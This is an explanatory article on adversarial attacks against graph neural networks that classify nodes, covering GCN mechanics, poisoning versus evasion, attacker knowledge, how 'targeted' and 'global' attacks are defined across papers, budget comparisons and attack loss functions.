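# Targeted and non-targeted adversarial attacks on graph neural networks that classify nodes

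## What is attacked when a graph neural network classifies nodes?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a network as input. The network consists of nodes, the links (edges) between them and usually some data about each node, called its features. One of the most common uses of a GNN is node classification, in which the model predicts each node's class from the node's own features, its neighbours and the known labels of some nodes. A biologist might use it to predict a protein's role in an interaction network, and an online shop might use it to sort customers into types. An adversarial attack on such a model is a small, deliberate change to the input network that makes the model label nodes wrongly. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) presented what they describe as the first study of such attacks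 on graphs with node features, along with an attack on single nodes called Nettack. They were concerned because node classifiers are used on the web, where spammers and fraudsters already plant false data.

In a citation graph, for example, each node is a paper, and an edge joins two papers if one cites the other (most work ignores the direction of the citation). For N papers, the adjacency matrix A is an N × N table of zeros and ones, with a one in row u, column v if papers u and v share an edge. The feature matrix X has one row per paper and one column per word in a fixed vocabulary, with a one wherever the paper's abstract contains the word. Some papers have a topic label, such as "neural networks" or "theory", and the model predicts the labels of the rest.

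Nearly every possible attack on this graph is an edit to A or X. Changing a 0 in A to a 1 inserts a false citation, changing a 1 to a 0 deletes a real citation, and flipping an entry of X adds or removes a word. An attacker can also inject fake papers, which adds rows to both matrices.

### The graph convolutional network

The model that most of these attacks take as their test case is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. Its two-layer form is

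Z = softmax(Â σ(Â X W₁) W₂)

The innermost product, X W₁, uses a learned weight matrix W₁ to turn each paper's long row of words into a short row of numbers (Kipf and Welling used 16 on their citation graphs). Multiplying by Â then replaces each paper's row with a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows, and σ sets negative numbers to zero. A second learned matrix, W₂, turns the result into one score per class for each paper, and a second multiplication by Â mixes each paper's scores with its neighbours' scores. Softmax rescales each paper's scores into probabilities that add up to one, so the entry of Z in row v, column c is the probability that paper v belongs to class c.

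The matrix Â is made from A by adding an edge from each node to itself, so that the node's own features are included in the mixing, and then giving every edge the weight 1/√(d_u d_v). Here d_u and d_v are the numbers of edges at its two ends, including self-edges. A paper with many citations therefore passes less along each of them. Training adjusts W₁ and W₂ so that the correct classes of the labelled papers get a high probability.

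The network multiplies by Â twice, and each multiplication moves information one step along the edges. The first combines each paper's words with those of its neighbours, and the second combines the results for v and its neighbours. The prediction for v therefore depends on features at most two hops away. Without σ, the two multiplications reduce to the single matrix Â², whose entry for v and j is the sum over all k of Â_vk Â_kj. This entry is zero unless a path of at most two edges connects v and j.

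Edge weights depend on how many edges a node has, so a new link between a paper two hops from v and a paper outside this range changes v's scores slightly, even though the outside paper's words don't affect them.

A GCN with K layers uses the features of nodes up to K hops away. Kipf and Welling got their best results with two or three layers, and two is still the usual choice. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) uses the same formula, also with two layers. They give over-smoothing as the reason, meaning that deeper GCNs tend to make all nodes look alike.

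### Why neighbours help and expose

Mixing information from a paper and its neighbours helps only if the neighbours are informative. In citation graphs they are, because papers mostly cite papers on their own topic. This tendency of linked nodes to share a class is called homophily. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, measure it as the fraction of edges that join two nodes of the same class. They call a graph homophilous when this fraction is far above the value expected if edges were placed at random, which is 1/7 for seven equally large classes.

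Roughly a quarter of the papers in two citation graphs get their correct label thanks to the links. On Cora, Kipf and Welling's GCN labelled 81.5% of the test papers correctly, while a network that used only the papers' words labelled 55.1% correctly. On Citeseer, the figures were 70.3% and 46.5%.

Because the model uses a node's neighbours to classify it, an attacker can change the node's prediction without touching any of its own features or edges, as Zügner and Günnemann (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, the paper that introduced the attack on overall accuracy now known as Metattack. In a small example, the model does only two rounds of plain averaging, and each node is a paper with a single number, its score for "neural networks" minus its score for "theory". Papers u and v both start at 0.2 and are linked only to each other. In each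 round, every paper takes the mean of its own number and its neighbours' numbers. Paper v therefore stays at 0.2, and the model correctly labels it "neural networks".

Now the attacker links u to two theory papers that each have the number −1. After the first round v is still 0.2, because it averages only itself and u, but u falls to (0.2 + 0.2 − 1 − 1)/4 = −0.4. The second round gives v (0.2 − 0.4)/2 = −0.1, and its label flips to "theory", although the attacker edited neither v's words nor its citations. Zügner and colleagues describe the same kind of attack in a social network, where a fraudster hijacks a few accounts and uses them to change the label of an account he doesn't control.

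The two false links in this example join papers of different classes, which fits what Zhu and colleagues prove about a two-layer GNN without σ. On a homophilous graph where the nodes near the target all have the same number of edges, a single edge change hurts the target's prediction only if it removes a same-class link or adds a cross-class one. They also prove that a change to the target's own edges does more damage than an indirect change further away. Many changes that lower homophily still do little harm. The result also depends on the graph being homophilous. If linked nodes mostly differ in class and have many edges, adding same-class links can hurt the prediction.

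### Before or after training

Attacks also differ in when they happen. In an evasion attack, the model trains on the clean graph, and the attacker then changes the graph before the model labels its nodes. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before the model trains on it. Poisoning is usually harder to compute because each change the attacker considers would also change the weights the model learns.

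Which of the two makes sense depends on how the model learns. Node classification is usually transductive, meaning that the whole graph is available during training, including the test nodes' features and edges but not their labels. In the citation example, all the papers are already in the database, but some lack a topic. In inductive learning, the model must label nodes that did not exist when it was trained, such as next year's papers.

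Zügner and colleagues argue that poisoning is the natural threat in the transductive case. The model learns from the same graph that it labels, so an attacker who has altered the graph has also altered the training data. Evasion requires an odd sequence of events, in which someone trains the model on a clean graph, the attacker alters the graph, and the model then labels the same nodes again without retraining.

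*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) proves that a defender who saves a copy of the clean training graph can defeat every evasion attack. Whenever a changed graph arrives, the defender discards it and runs the model on the saved copy. Accuracy stays the same, even though the model has learned nothing about resisting attacks. This defense fails against poisoning, because there the defender never had a clean copy to save.

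Gosch and colleagues found something close to this in practice. Earlier studies had trained GNNs on deliberately perturbed graphs and reported better robustness. Most of that gain came from an extra step that leaked information about the clean graph: a first model guessed the unlabelled nodes' classes on the clean graph, and the final model trained on those guesses. When the same training method was applied to a more flexible GNN, which learns how much weight to give each hop, accuracy on Cora stayed almost constant under severe attack. The model had in effect learned to ignore the edges and reproduce the guesses.

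Not everyone concludes that researchers should study poisoning. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) argues for evasion with inductive learning, because a poisoning study must define which changes a defender would miss, and graphs have no good equivalent of the limit on pixel changes used for images. *EvA* (2025), a paper on evolutionary attacks, also prefers the inductive setting, arguing that the transductive one gives a false sense of robustness. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) keeps the transductive setting and runs every attack as both poisoning and evasion. The memorisation problem mainly undermines claims about defences, since an evasion attack that fools an ordinary GCN with no saved copy to fall back on is still a successful attack.

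### What the attacker knows and may change

The model under attack is the victim model, and attackers differ in how much they know about it. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, sort them into three levels:

- A white-box attacker knows everything, including the victim's weights, the graph and the training labels.
- A gray-box attacker has the graph and the training labels but not the victim's weights.
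- A black-box attacker has neither weights nor labels. This attacker can see A and X, and can query the victim for its outputs.

Even in the gray-box setting, the attacker has every paper, citation and label that the victim trains on. Nettack and Metattack both use this setting, and *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026), a paper on defences, still calls gray-box poisoning of the whole graph the commonly used scenario.

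A gray-box attacker doesn't have the victim's weights, so it trains a substitute, called the surrogate model, and uses it to compute the changes. Nettack and Metattack both use a GCN with σ removed, softmax(Â² X W), in which a single matrix W replaces W₁ and W₂. This makes the effect of a change much easier to compute. The attacker assumes that changes that fool the surrogate will also fool the victim, so each experiment on a separately trained victim also tests this assumption.

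A budget, written Δ, caps the number of changes the attacker can make. Zügner and colleagues count each flipped feature and each added or removed edge as one change. Without a cap, the problem would be trivial because the attacker could replace the graph.

Researchers measure how close an attack came to succeeding by the classification margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. Suppose a GCN gives a neural-networks paper a probability of 0.62 for "neural networks", 0.25 for "probabilistic models" and 0.13 for all other classes together. The margin is 0.62 − 0.25 = 0.37. If an attack changes the first two probabilities to 0.31 and 0.52, the margin becomes 0.31 − 0.52 = −0.21, and the paper is misclassified because the margin is negative. When the scores are probabilities, the margin always lies between −1 and 1. An attack that lowered it from 0.37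 to 0.02 would have narrowly failed.

### The graphs that recur

The same few graphs recur throughout this literature. Cora-ML and Citeseer are citation graphs. PolBlogs is a network of political blogs from the time of the 2004 US election. It has no node features, so a model can use only the links. The sizes below are for the largest connected part of each graph. The last column gives the share of unlabelled nodes that a GCN misclassified before any attack in Zügner and Günnemann's experiments, where 10% of the nodes had labels.

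| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Average edges per node | Features | Classes | GCN error before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 7,981 | 5.7 | 2,879 | 7 | 16.6% |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,757 | 3.6 | 3,703 | 6 | 28.5% |
| PolBlogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | 27.4 | none | 2 | 6.4% |

Different papers can use different graphs under the same or similar names, so their accuracies aren't always comparable. The Cora that Kipf and Welling used has 2,708 nodes and is a different graph from Cora-ML, and their version of Citeseer has 3,327 nodes. All of these graphs are far smaller than a real social network.

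A budget of five per cent of Cora-ML's edges allows 399 edge changes, while a typical paper in the graph has fewer than six edges. Those changes would be minor if spread over the whole graph, but they could replace the entire neighbourhoods of a few dozen papers. How an attacker uses the budget depends on the goal. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one chosen node or a small chosen set. In a global attack, the attacker wants a single changed graph to lower the model's accuracy over all test nodes.

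## What makes an attack targeted or non-targeted?

Both definitions specify which nodes the model gets wrong, but not which wrong label it gives them, and an attacker may care about that too. Suppose an online shop uses a GNN to label its customers "private", "business" or "fraudulent", and a fraudster wants the model to mislabel his account. Either of the other two labels might suit him, but if the shop audits its business customers, he needs the model to label him "private".

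Security researchers distinguish attack specificity, which is whether the attacker cares which inputs the model gets wrong, from error specificity, which is whether the attacker cares which wrong class it predicts. People use "targeted" for both. Papers on graphs mostly use the word for an attack on a chosen node, while papers on images use it for an attack that produces a chosen wrong class. For example, a fraudster who wants his own account misclassified but would accept any wrong label is making a targeted attack by the graph convention and a non-targeted one by the image convention.

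### From spam filters to images

Graph researchers use a meaning of "targeted" that comes from work on spam filters and intrusion detectors. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) sort attacks along three independent axes: whether the attacker can influence the training data, whether the attack lets harmful inputs through or blocks harmless ones, and how specific the attack is. A targeted attack focuses on one input, while an indiscriminate attack covers a broad class of inputs. They describe each axis, especially specificity, as a spectrum.

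In their examples, "indiscriminate" covers two different aims. A spammer with many variants of the same message needs only one to get through, and may mistrain the filter to achieve this. Another attacker may want the filter to block a large part of all legitimate email. This second attack is much like a global attack on a graph, because every extra mistake helps the attacker.

Error specificity is not part of this scheme because Barreno and colleagues considered only two classes, harmful and benign. If the filter misclassifies a spam message, the only wrong label it can give is benign. They left problems with more classes to future work. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) introduced error specificity for such problems. The error is specific if the attacker wants an input to end up in a particular wrong class, and generic if any wrong class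 will do. Biggio and Roli (2017) use both kinds of specificity with the same definitions in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of more than ten years of research on attacking machine learning.

Biggio and Roli mention in a footnote that an earlier paper called attacks targeted or indiscriminate depending on whether the attacker wanted a specific or a generic error. They decline to use the terms this way because readers could confuse it with the older usage. However, the earlier paper's usage became the standard one in image classification. An attack is targeted if it makes a model classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign in particular, and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

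This makes sense for images. Researchers usually attack each test image separately, and changing one image doesn't affect how a trained model classifies the others. Since the image to attack is already given, the attacker's main choice is which wrong class to aim for. In a graph, changing a single edge can alter the predictions for many nodes, so the attacker has to decide which of those nodes matter.

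Some later work avoids the ambiguous word. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning attacks, has separate columns for "sample specific" and "error specific" in its table of attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, contains the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). As the OECD summarises it, the taxonomy has five dimensions: the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, the attacker's goals (violations of availability, integrity or privacy), the attacker's capabilities and access, and the attacker's knowledge. Neither kind of specificity is a separate dimension.

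### How "targeted" came to mean a chosen node

The first attacks on GNN node classifiers, including Nettack and the reinforcement-learning attack RL-S2V, appeared in 2018 and aimed at single nodes. When Zügner and Günnemann introduced Metattack in 2019, they described all earlier attacks on node classification as targeted, meaning that they aim to make the model misclassify "a specific single node". They called their own attack "global and unspecific (regarding the type of misclassification)". "Unspecific" refers to error specificity, meaning that any wrong class counts as a success.

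*A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graphs* (2020) lists among its contributions clear definitions for concepts that were then "inconsistent". In a survey from the same year, Jin and colleagues distinguish attacks by the set of victim nodes V_t, whose predictions the attacker tries to change. An attack is targeted if V_t is a small set of test nodes, which they write as V_t ⊂ V, where V is the set of all nodes. It is untargeted if the attacker wants bad overall performance on all test data, which they write as V_t = V. Their code library of representative attacks and defences, DeepRobust, keeps targeted and global attacks in separate folders.

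The words and the symbols in this definition don't quite match. Any set that leaves out at least one node satisfies V_t ⊂ V, so on Cora-ML a set of 5 nodes qualifies, and so does a set of 2,500 out of 2,810. Taken literally, the symbols even make Metattack a targeted attack, because the test nodes it attacks exclude the labelled training nodes and so are only part of V. The distinction therefore depends on the word "small", for which Jin and colleagues give no number.

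Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018) make the same split under different names in their survey *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*. An availability attack aims to reduce the system's total performance, while an integrity attack aims to reduce performance on a few target instances, which may be nodes, links or whole graphs. They add that total performance stays the same or nearly the same in an integrity attack, a condition that Jin and colleagues don't impose. An attack that changes the prediction for only one node meets this condition almost automatically, since one extra mistake among the roughly 2,500 unlabelled nodes of Cora-ML lowers accuracy by 0.04 percentage points. But the condition would exclude an attack that causes its target to be misclassified by ruining the predictions for everything nearby.

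"Availability" and "integrity" are awkward names for non-targeted and targeted attacks. Barreno and colleagues treat the kind of damage and the specificity of an attack as independent. One of their examples is a targeted availability attack, in which the attacker gets a filter to block one particular legitimate message. The equivalent on a graph would be getting one honest customer labelled as fraudulent. Sun and colleagues would have to call this an integrity attack because it has a single target.

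The NIST terms "integrity violation" and "availability breakdown" don't clearly separate targeted from global attacks. In a set of slides, Vassilev defines an integrity violation as causing incorrect model output, and an availability breakdown as disrupting timely and reliable access to the model. By these definitions, Metattack, a global attack, is also an integrity violation, since the victim model keeps running but gives more wrong labels. "Targeted" and "global" are safer terms for attacks on node classification, as long as the reader knows that both refer to nodes.

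### Graph papers that use the word for the class

Not every graph paper follows this convention. Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues (2020), in *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks*, study an attacker who controls one node and changes its features or one of its edges to alter the prediction for another specific node. They apply the image convention to nodes, calling the attack non-targeted if the attacker accepts a change to any other class and targeted if the attacker picks the new label.

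Their main table gives test accuracy under "non-targeted" attacks, in which the attacker makes a separate change for each victim node. The accuracy is the share of test nodes that the model still labels correctly when each faces its own attack. For a GCN on Cora, the basic attack on features lowers it from 80.5% to 71.5%. A reader who knows only the graph convention could easily mistake this drop for the effect of a global attack, where a single changed graph would produce the whole drop.

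Finkelshtein and colleagues report the attacks with a chosen label in an appendix, where they use a different measure, the share of test nodes that the attacker forced into that label. On Cora, the basic attack succeeded on 9.1% of the nodes. A much stronger version, which adds or removes one edge chosen from anywhere in the graph, succeeded on 59.4%. When the attacker accepted any wrong class, the stronger version left 70.3% of the test nodes mislabelled, though this includes the 19.5% that the GCN got wrong before any attack. The appendix covers three citation graphs with seven, six and three classes. It leaves out their Twitter graph, which has only two classes, so changing a node's label also determines its new one.

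Their definition of "non-targeted" differs from Metattack's in another way. It requires the attack to change the model's original prediction, whereas Zügner and Günnemann want the prediction to differ from the true class. If the model was already wrong about a node, changing its prediction might correct it. Jin and colleagues let the attacker use either the predicted or the true class as the reference.

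*A Targeted Universal Attack on Graph Convolutional Network* (Dai, Zhu and Luo, 2020) also calls an attack targeted when the attacker chooses the class that victim nodes should be given. An attack is universal if the same prepared perturbation works on any input. In this attack, the attacker picks a few nodes of one class, called attacker nodes, and strengthens them by attaching fake nodes. The GCN should then give that class to any node that the attacker links to the attacker nodes. With three attacker nodes and six fake nodes, this worked on about 83% of victim nodes on average over three datasets. The paper calls an earlier universal attack by Zang and colleagues untargeted because any wrong class counts as a success.

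The meaning of "targeted" can shift even within one paper. In their review of earlier work, Dai and colleagues describe attacks that attach fake nodes directly to particular victims as "targeted node attacks", which seems to follow the graph convention. Jin and colleagues openly switch conventions when they discuss models that classify whole graphs, such as molecules. For these models, they say that a targeted attack induces a specific label and an untargeted attack induces any wrong label. The image convention fits here because each graph is a separate input, like a photograph.

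The table lists the main terms. An attack on a chosen node is also called "local", and many papers write "non-targeted" where Jin and colleagues write "untargeted".

| Source | Chosen inputs | Inputs in general | Chosen wrong class | Any wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues | targeted | indiscriminate | – | – |
| Biggio and Roli | targeted | indiscriminate | specific | generic |
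| Zügner and Günnemann | targeted | global | – | unspecific |
| Jin and colleagues, for nodes | targeted | untargeted | – | – |
| Jin and colleagues, for whole graphs | – | – | targeted | untargeted |
| Sun and colleagues | integrity | availability | – | – |
| Finkelshtein and colleagues | – | – | targeted | non-targeted |
| Dai and colleagues | – | universal | targeted | untargeted |

### The four combinations

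Crossing the choice of nodes with the choice of class gives four kinds of attack, and three of them have a clear example.

| | Any wrong class | A chosen wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen node | Nettack: the model must give one named paper any topic but its own | The "targeted" attack of Finkelshtein and colleagues: the model must give one named node the label that the attacker picked |
| All test nodes | Metattack: the model must mislabel as many papers as possible, in any way | No well-known example; the universal attack of Dai and colleagues comes closest |

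The universal attack fits the last cell imperfectly. The attacker can prepare the fake nodes without choosing a victim, but must then link each victim to the attacker nodes individually. A proper example would be a single changed graph that moves as many test nodes as possible into one class. A gang of fraudsters with hundreds of accounts might want this if it needed the shop's model to classify them all as "private".

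This aim is old. In Barreno and colleagues' terms, it is an indiscriminate integrity attack, such as disguising any spam so that the filter classifies it as legitimate. With only two classes, an attacker who wants harmful inputs to get through has only one wrong label to aim for.

The lack of a standard graph attack of this kind may be partly due to how researchers score global attacks. If the aim is the lowest possible accuracy, restricting mistakes to one chosen class cannot help and may limit the damage. An attacker who wants every misclassified paper to be labeled "theory" cannot cause mistakes on papers that truly belong to that class. On a graph with seven equally large classes, the attack can therefore cause mistakes on at most about 86% of the nodes. On a graph with two equally large classes, such as liberal and conservative blogs, the limit is half.

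The two kinds of specificity are not fully independent across a whole graph. If the attacker chooses which wrong class the model should predict, nodes that truly belong to that class cannot be victims, so even an attack that names no nodes is directed at only part of the graph. For a single node, the attacker can choose any wrong class, but a two-class graph such as PolBlogs has only one.

### Timing, knowledge and the kind of change

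Whether an attack is targeted or global does not determine when it happens, what the attacker knows or what the attacker changes. Sun and colleagues argue that when an attack poisons the training data, a defender can detect an availability attack more easily than an integrity attack. They conclude that meaningful studies of availability attacks generally use evasion. Metattack is an exception, because it is a global attack that poisons the training data.

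Jin and colleagues classify fourteen attacks or groups of attacks, and count seven as targeted, five as untargeted and two as both. Some of those that apply to node classification are these:

| Attack | Goal | Timing | Attacker's knowledge | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | targeted | evasion and poisoning | gray-box | edges, features |
| RL-S2V | targeted | evasion | black-box | edges |
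| PGD and Min-max | global | evasion and poisoning | white-box | edges |
| Metattack | global | poisoning | gray-box | edges |
| NIPA | global | poisoning | gray-box | injected nodes |
| IG-FGSM and IG-JSMA | both | evasion | white-box | edges, features |
| Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack | both | poisoning | black-box | edges |

Both targeted and non-targeted attacks occur with evasion and with poisoning, at all three levels of knowledge, and with changes to edges and to features. The only injection attack in the table, NIPA, is global, but Dai and colleagues mention two targeted ones, GreedyAttack and GreedyGAN, in which the attacker attaches fake nodes to a chosen victim. Some of these properties come from the published version of an attack and not from its goal. For instance, Zügner and Günnemann use Metattack to change only edges, but note that an attacker could easily use it to change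 features as well.

### Classifying an attack from its paper

A title or abstract may use "targeted" in either sense, so readers can better identify the type of attack from the paper's definition of success. This definition usually appears under a heading such as "problem definition" or "attacker's goal".

1. Find out whether the attacker wants the model to get a chosen few nodes wrong (targeted, by the graph convention) or all test nodes (global).
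2. Check whether one changed graph produces the reported result. If the attacker returns to the clean graph and makes a new change for each victim, the attack is targeted, even if the paper reports an average over the whole test set.
3. Look for a label that the attacker picks, such as the y_adv in the formulas of Finkelshtein and colleagues. If there isn't one, any wrong class counts. Check too whether "wrong" means different from the true class or from the model's earlier prediction.
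4. Record the timing, the attacker's knowledge and the kind of change separately.

By this procedure, the "non-targeted" single-node attack is a targeted attack that accepts any wrong class, because the attacker attacks one named victim, makes a separate change for each victim and does not choose the wrong label. The universal attack of Dai and colleagues belongs with the cases between targeted and global attacks. The attacker prepares one set of fake nodes for all possible victims, as in a global attack, but then adds links for one victim at a time, as in a targeted one.

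## How do the two goals differ mathematically?

A targeted attacker has an easier task than a non-targeted one because it can change the clean graph separately for each target node, while a non-targeted attacker must do all the damage with a single changed graph. When both goals are defined over the same set of graphs, this can be written as a short inequality.

Let Φ be the set of graphs that the attacker may produce. For Metattack, Zügner and Günnemann allow every graph that stays within the budget Δ, leaves no node without edges and barely alters the distribution of edges per node. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) imposes only a budget and defines Φ the same way for both kinds of attack.

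Let f_v(G′) be the label that the model gives node v on graph G′, and y_v the node's true class. The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The goal of a targeted attack on v is then

max over G′ in Φ of 1[f_v(G′) ≠ y_v]

and the goal of a global attack on n test nodes is

max over G′ in Φ of (1/n) Σ_v 1[f_v(G′) ≠ y_v]

The first expression equals 1 if at least one allowed graph makes the model mislabel v. The second is the highest misclassification rate that any single allowed graph can cause. Both expressions cover evasion and poisoning. For poisoning, f_v(G′) is the label from a model trained on G′ with a fixed random seed, so the same graph always gives the same labels.

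### One graph per node or one graph for all

Suppose an attacker goes through the n test nodes one at a time, starts from the clean graph each time, and reports the share of nodes that the model ended up mislabelling. This share is the average of n targeted goals. For the same Φ, it can never be smaller than the result of the best global attack:

(1/n) Σ_v max over G′ in Φ of 1[f_v(G′) ≠ y_v] ≥ max over G′ in Φ of (1/n) Σ_v 1[f_v(G′) ≠ y_v]

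To see why, let G* be the graph in Φ that does the most damage overall. An attacker who cares only about v could choose it too, so if the model mislabels v on G*, the targeted attack on v also succeeds. This is true of every node, so the average success rate of the targeted attacks is at least the fraction of nodes mislabeled on G*.

An example shows how large the gap can be. A model labels three nodes correctly, and the attacker can flip three edges (adding an edge if it is absent or removing it if it is present). Each flip makes the model mislabel a different node and doesn't change the labels it gives the other two.

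| Flips allowed | Nodes mislabelled in separate attacks | Nodes mislabelled in one joint attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

With n nodes and n such flips, a budget of one flip gives a success rate of 100% for the separate attacks and 1/n for the joint attack. The ratio of these rates cannot exceed n, because a joint attack can break at least one node if any node is vulnerable, but n is large on real graphs. A paper could truthfully report that one flip is enough to fool the model about any given node in Cora-ML, even if no single flip fools it about more than one node.

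The two sides are equal exactly when some graph in Φ breaks every node that any graph in Φ can break. This happens if there is only one test node, or if no node is vulnerable. It also happens if one flip near a well-connected node breaks all the vulnerable nodes, or if the budget allows all the necessary flips and they don't interfere with each other, as in the last row of the table.

Flips often interfere with each other. Suppose paper u has two neighbours, one about neural networks and one about theory. If the attacker links u to several theory papers, both neighbours move towards the label "theory", which makes the first more likely to be misclassified and the second less likely. Linking u to neural-networks papers has the opposite effect. Separate attacks can use a different kind of link for each neighbour, but in a joint attack the two kinds counteract each other, and a larger budget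 may not help. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, describe such changes as mutually exclusive because the attacker has to insert certain edges to break some nodes and leave the same edges out to break others.

### Budgets are rarely equal

The inequality compares attacks with the same budget, which published experiments seldom do. For a targeted attack, the budget usually depends on the target's degree (its number of edges). One common rule sets the budget at the degree plus two. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) uses a percentage of the degree, such as 25%, 50% or 100%, and only targets for which this allows at least one flip. For a global attack, the budget is normally a percentage of all the edges in the graph. Zügner and Günnemann use 1%, 5% and 10%, and Mujkanovic and colleagues use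 5% for evasion and 2.5% for poisoning in their main comparison.

These rules give very different amounts on Cora-ML, where Zügner and Günnemann leave 90% of the nodes, or 2,529, unlabelled.

| Rule | Kind of attack | Budget on Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|
| Degree plus 2 | targeted | 5 flips for a target with 3 edges |
| 100% of the degree | targeted | 3 flips for the same target |
| 25% of the degree | targeted | less than one flip, so the target is unsuitable |
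| 5% of all edges | global | 399 flips for 2,529 nodes, or 0.16 per node |

Under the first rule, the target with three edges gets about 30 times as many flips as the global attack allows per node on average. If every unlabelled node received a budget of its degree plus two, the budgets would total about 19,400 flips, more than twice the number of edges in the whole graph. Carrying out all of these attacks together would therefore not be a small change to the graph.

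The figure of 0.16 flips per node understates what a global attacker can do, since one flip can affect many nodes and the attacker can ignore those that are hard to break. In experiments on Cora-ML by Geisler and colleagues, flipping 5% of the edges lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 71.3% in the most damaging case. That is roughly 300 extra mistakes, at between one and two flips each. In their targeted attacks on a GCN on the same graph, a budget equal to the target's degree fooled the model on about 96% of targets, and a quarter of the degree was enough for 38%. The 96% is so much larger than the 11-point drop in accuracy mainly because the targeted attacker started from the original graph and had a generous budget for every target.

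A budget set as a fixed percentage of edges also allows different numbers of flips per node on different graphs. Five per cent is about 188 flips on Citeseer, or 0.10 per unlabelled node if 90% of the nodes are unlabelled. On PolBlogs, which has far more edges per node, it is about 836 flips, or 0.76 per unlabelled node. The budget per attacked node also depends on the share of nodes under attack. Geisler and colleagues point out that in one of their larger citation graphs, with about 169,000 papers, only 29% of the nodes are test nodes, while the budget counts the edges of the whole graph. Each attacked node there gets in effect about four times the budget it would get on a graph like Cora-ML.

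With unequal budgets, the inequality can reverse. If each of three nodes takes two flips to break, separate attacks with one flip each break none, while a joint attack with six flips can break all three. A global result that looks stronger than a targeted one is therefore consistent with the mathematics, but it means the budgets differed.

Some formulas include a factor of two because flipping one undirected edge changes two entries of the adjacency matrix. For a budget of Δ flips, Zügner and Günnemann, like Mujkanovic and colleagues, limit the number of changed entries to 2Δ.

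### Why the two goals need different losses

Neither goal is easy to optimise directly. The number of mislabelled nodes changes only when a predicted label changes, so its gradient can't be used to choose which edge to flip next. Attackers therefore maximise a smoother substitute, the attack loss.

For a single node, the classification margin works well. Attackers usually compute it from the logits, which are the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. If z_c is the logit of class c and y is the true class, the logit margin is

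m = z_y − (the highest z_c among the other classes)

The logarithm of a softmax probability is the logit minus a term shared by all classes, so m is also the difference between two log-probabilities. Zügner and colleagues define Nettack's goal as this difference with its sign reversed. Any change that lowers m brings the target closer to a wrong label or, if it is already misclassified, widens the margin of the error. The whole budget is available for attacking this one node.

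Many attacks use cross-entropy instead, which is −ln p_y, where p_y is the model's probability for the true class. Classifiers usually train by minimising this quantity, so maximising it is an obvious way to attack them. But even for one node, cross-entropy can be higher on a graph where the attack fails than on one where it succeeds. Suppose that on one changed graph, a paper's true topic gets a probability of 0.45 and another topic gets 0.55. On a second changed graph, the true topic gets 0.40 and two other topics get 0.30 each. Cross-entropy is higher on the second graph (0.92 against 0.80), although the model mislabels the paper only on the first. The margin ranks the graphs correctly, which is why Mujkanovic and colleagues use the logit margin to attack single nodes. Geisler and colleagues consider cross-entropy often good enough for one node. The wrong ranking can't occur with only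 two classes, because cross-entropy then depends only on the margin and rises whenever the margin falls.

A global attack usually averages the loss over many nodes, and here both cross-entropy and the plain margin can fail badly. Take two nodes with logit margins of −2 and +0.3, so that the model already mislabels the first and narrowly gets the second right. The attacker has one flip left, which could push either the first node from −2 to −5 or the second from +0.3 to −0.1. Only the second option causes a new mistake. The table shows how much each option raises the summed loss, with cross-entropy computed for two classes.

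| Loss that the attacker maximises | First node, −2 to −5 | Second node, +0.3 to −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, ln(1 + e^(−m)) | 2.88 | 0.19 |
| Plain margin, −m | 3.00 | 0.40 |
| Carlini-Wagner loss, min(−m, 0) | 0 | 0.30 |
| Tanh margin, tanh(−m) | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| New mistakes | 0 | 1 |

Cross-entropy and the plain margin both score the useless flip much higher, so an attacker who maximizes either one picks it. Neither loss has an upper limit, so the attacker can always increase it by making the model more confident in an existing mistake. A targeted attacker doesn't face this choice, because he only needs the model to misclassify the target.

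The Carlini-Wagner loss, named after two researchers who attacked image classifiers, stops rising for a node once the model mislabels it. An attack that maximizes this loss therefore picks the right flip in this example. However, a given fall in the margin raises the loss equally for all nodes that the model gets right. Lowering a third node's margin from +4 to +3 would raise the loss by 1, more than mislabelling the second node does, even though the third node's label wouldn't change. Geisler and colleagues note that, in the worst case, an attack using this loss uses up its whole budget on nodes that the model classifies confidently, without changing any labels.

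Their own proposal, the tanh margin, uses the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that is steep near zero and flattens towards −1 and 1. Moving the third node from +4 to +3 raises the tanh margin by only 0.004. The loss therefore directs the budget to nodes near the boundary between a right and a wrong label, where a small change is most likely to alter the label.

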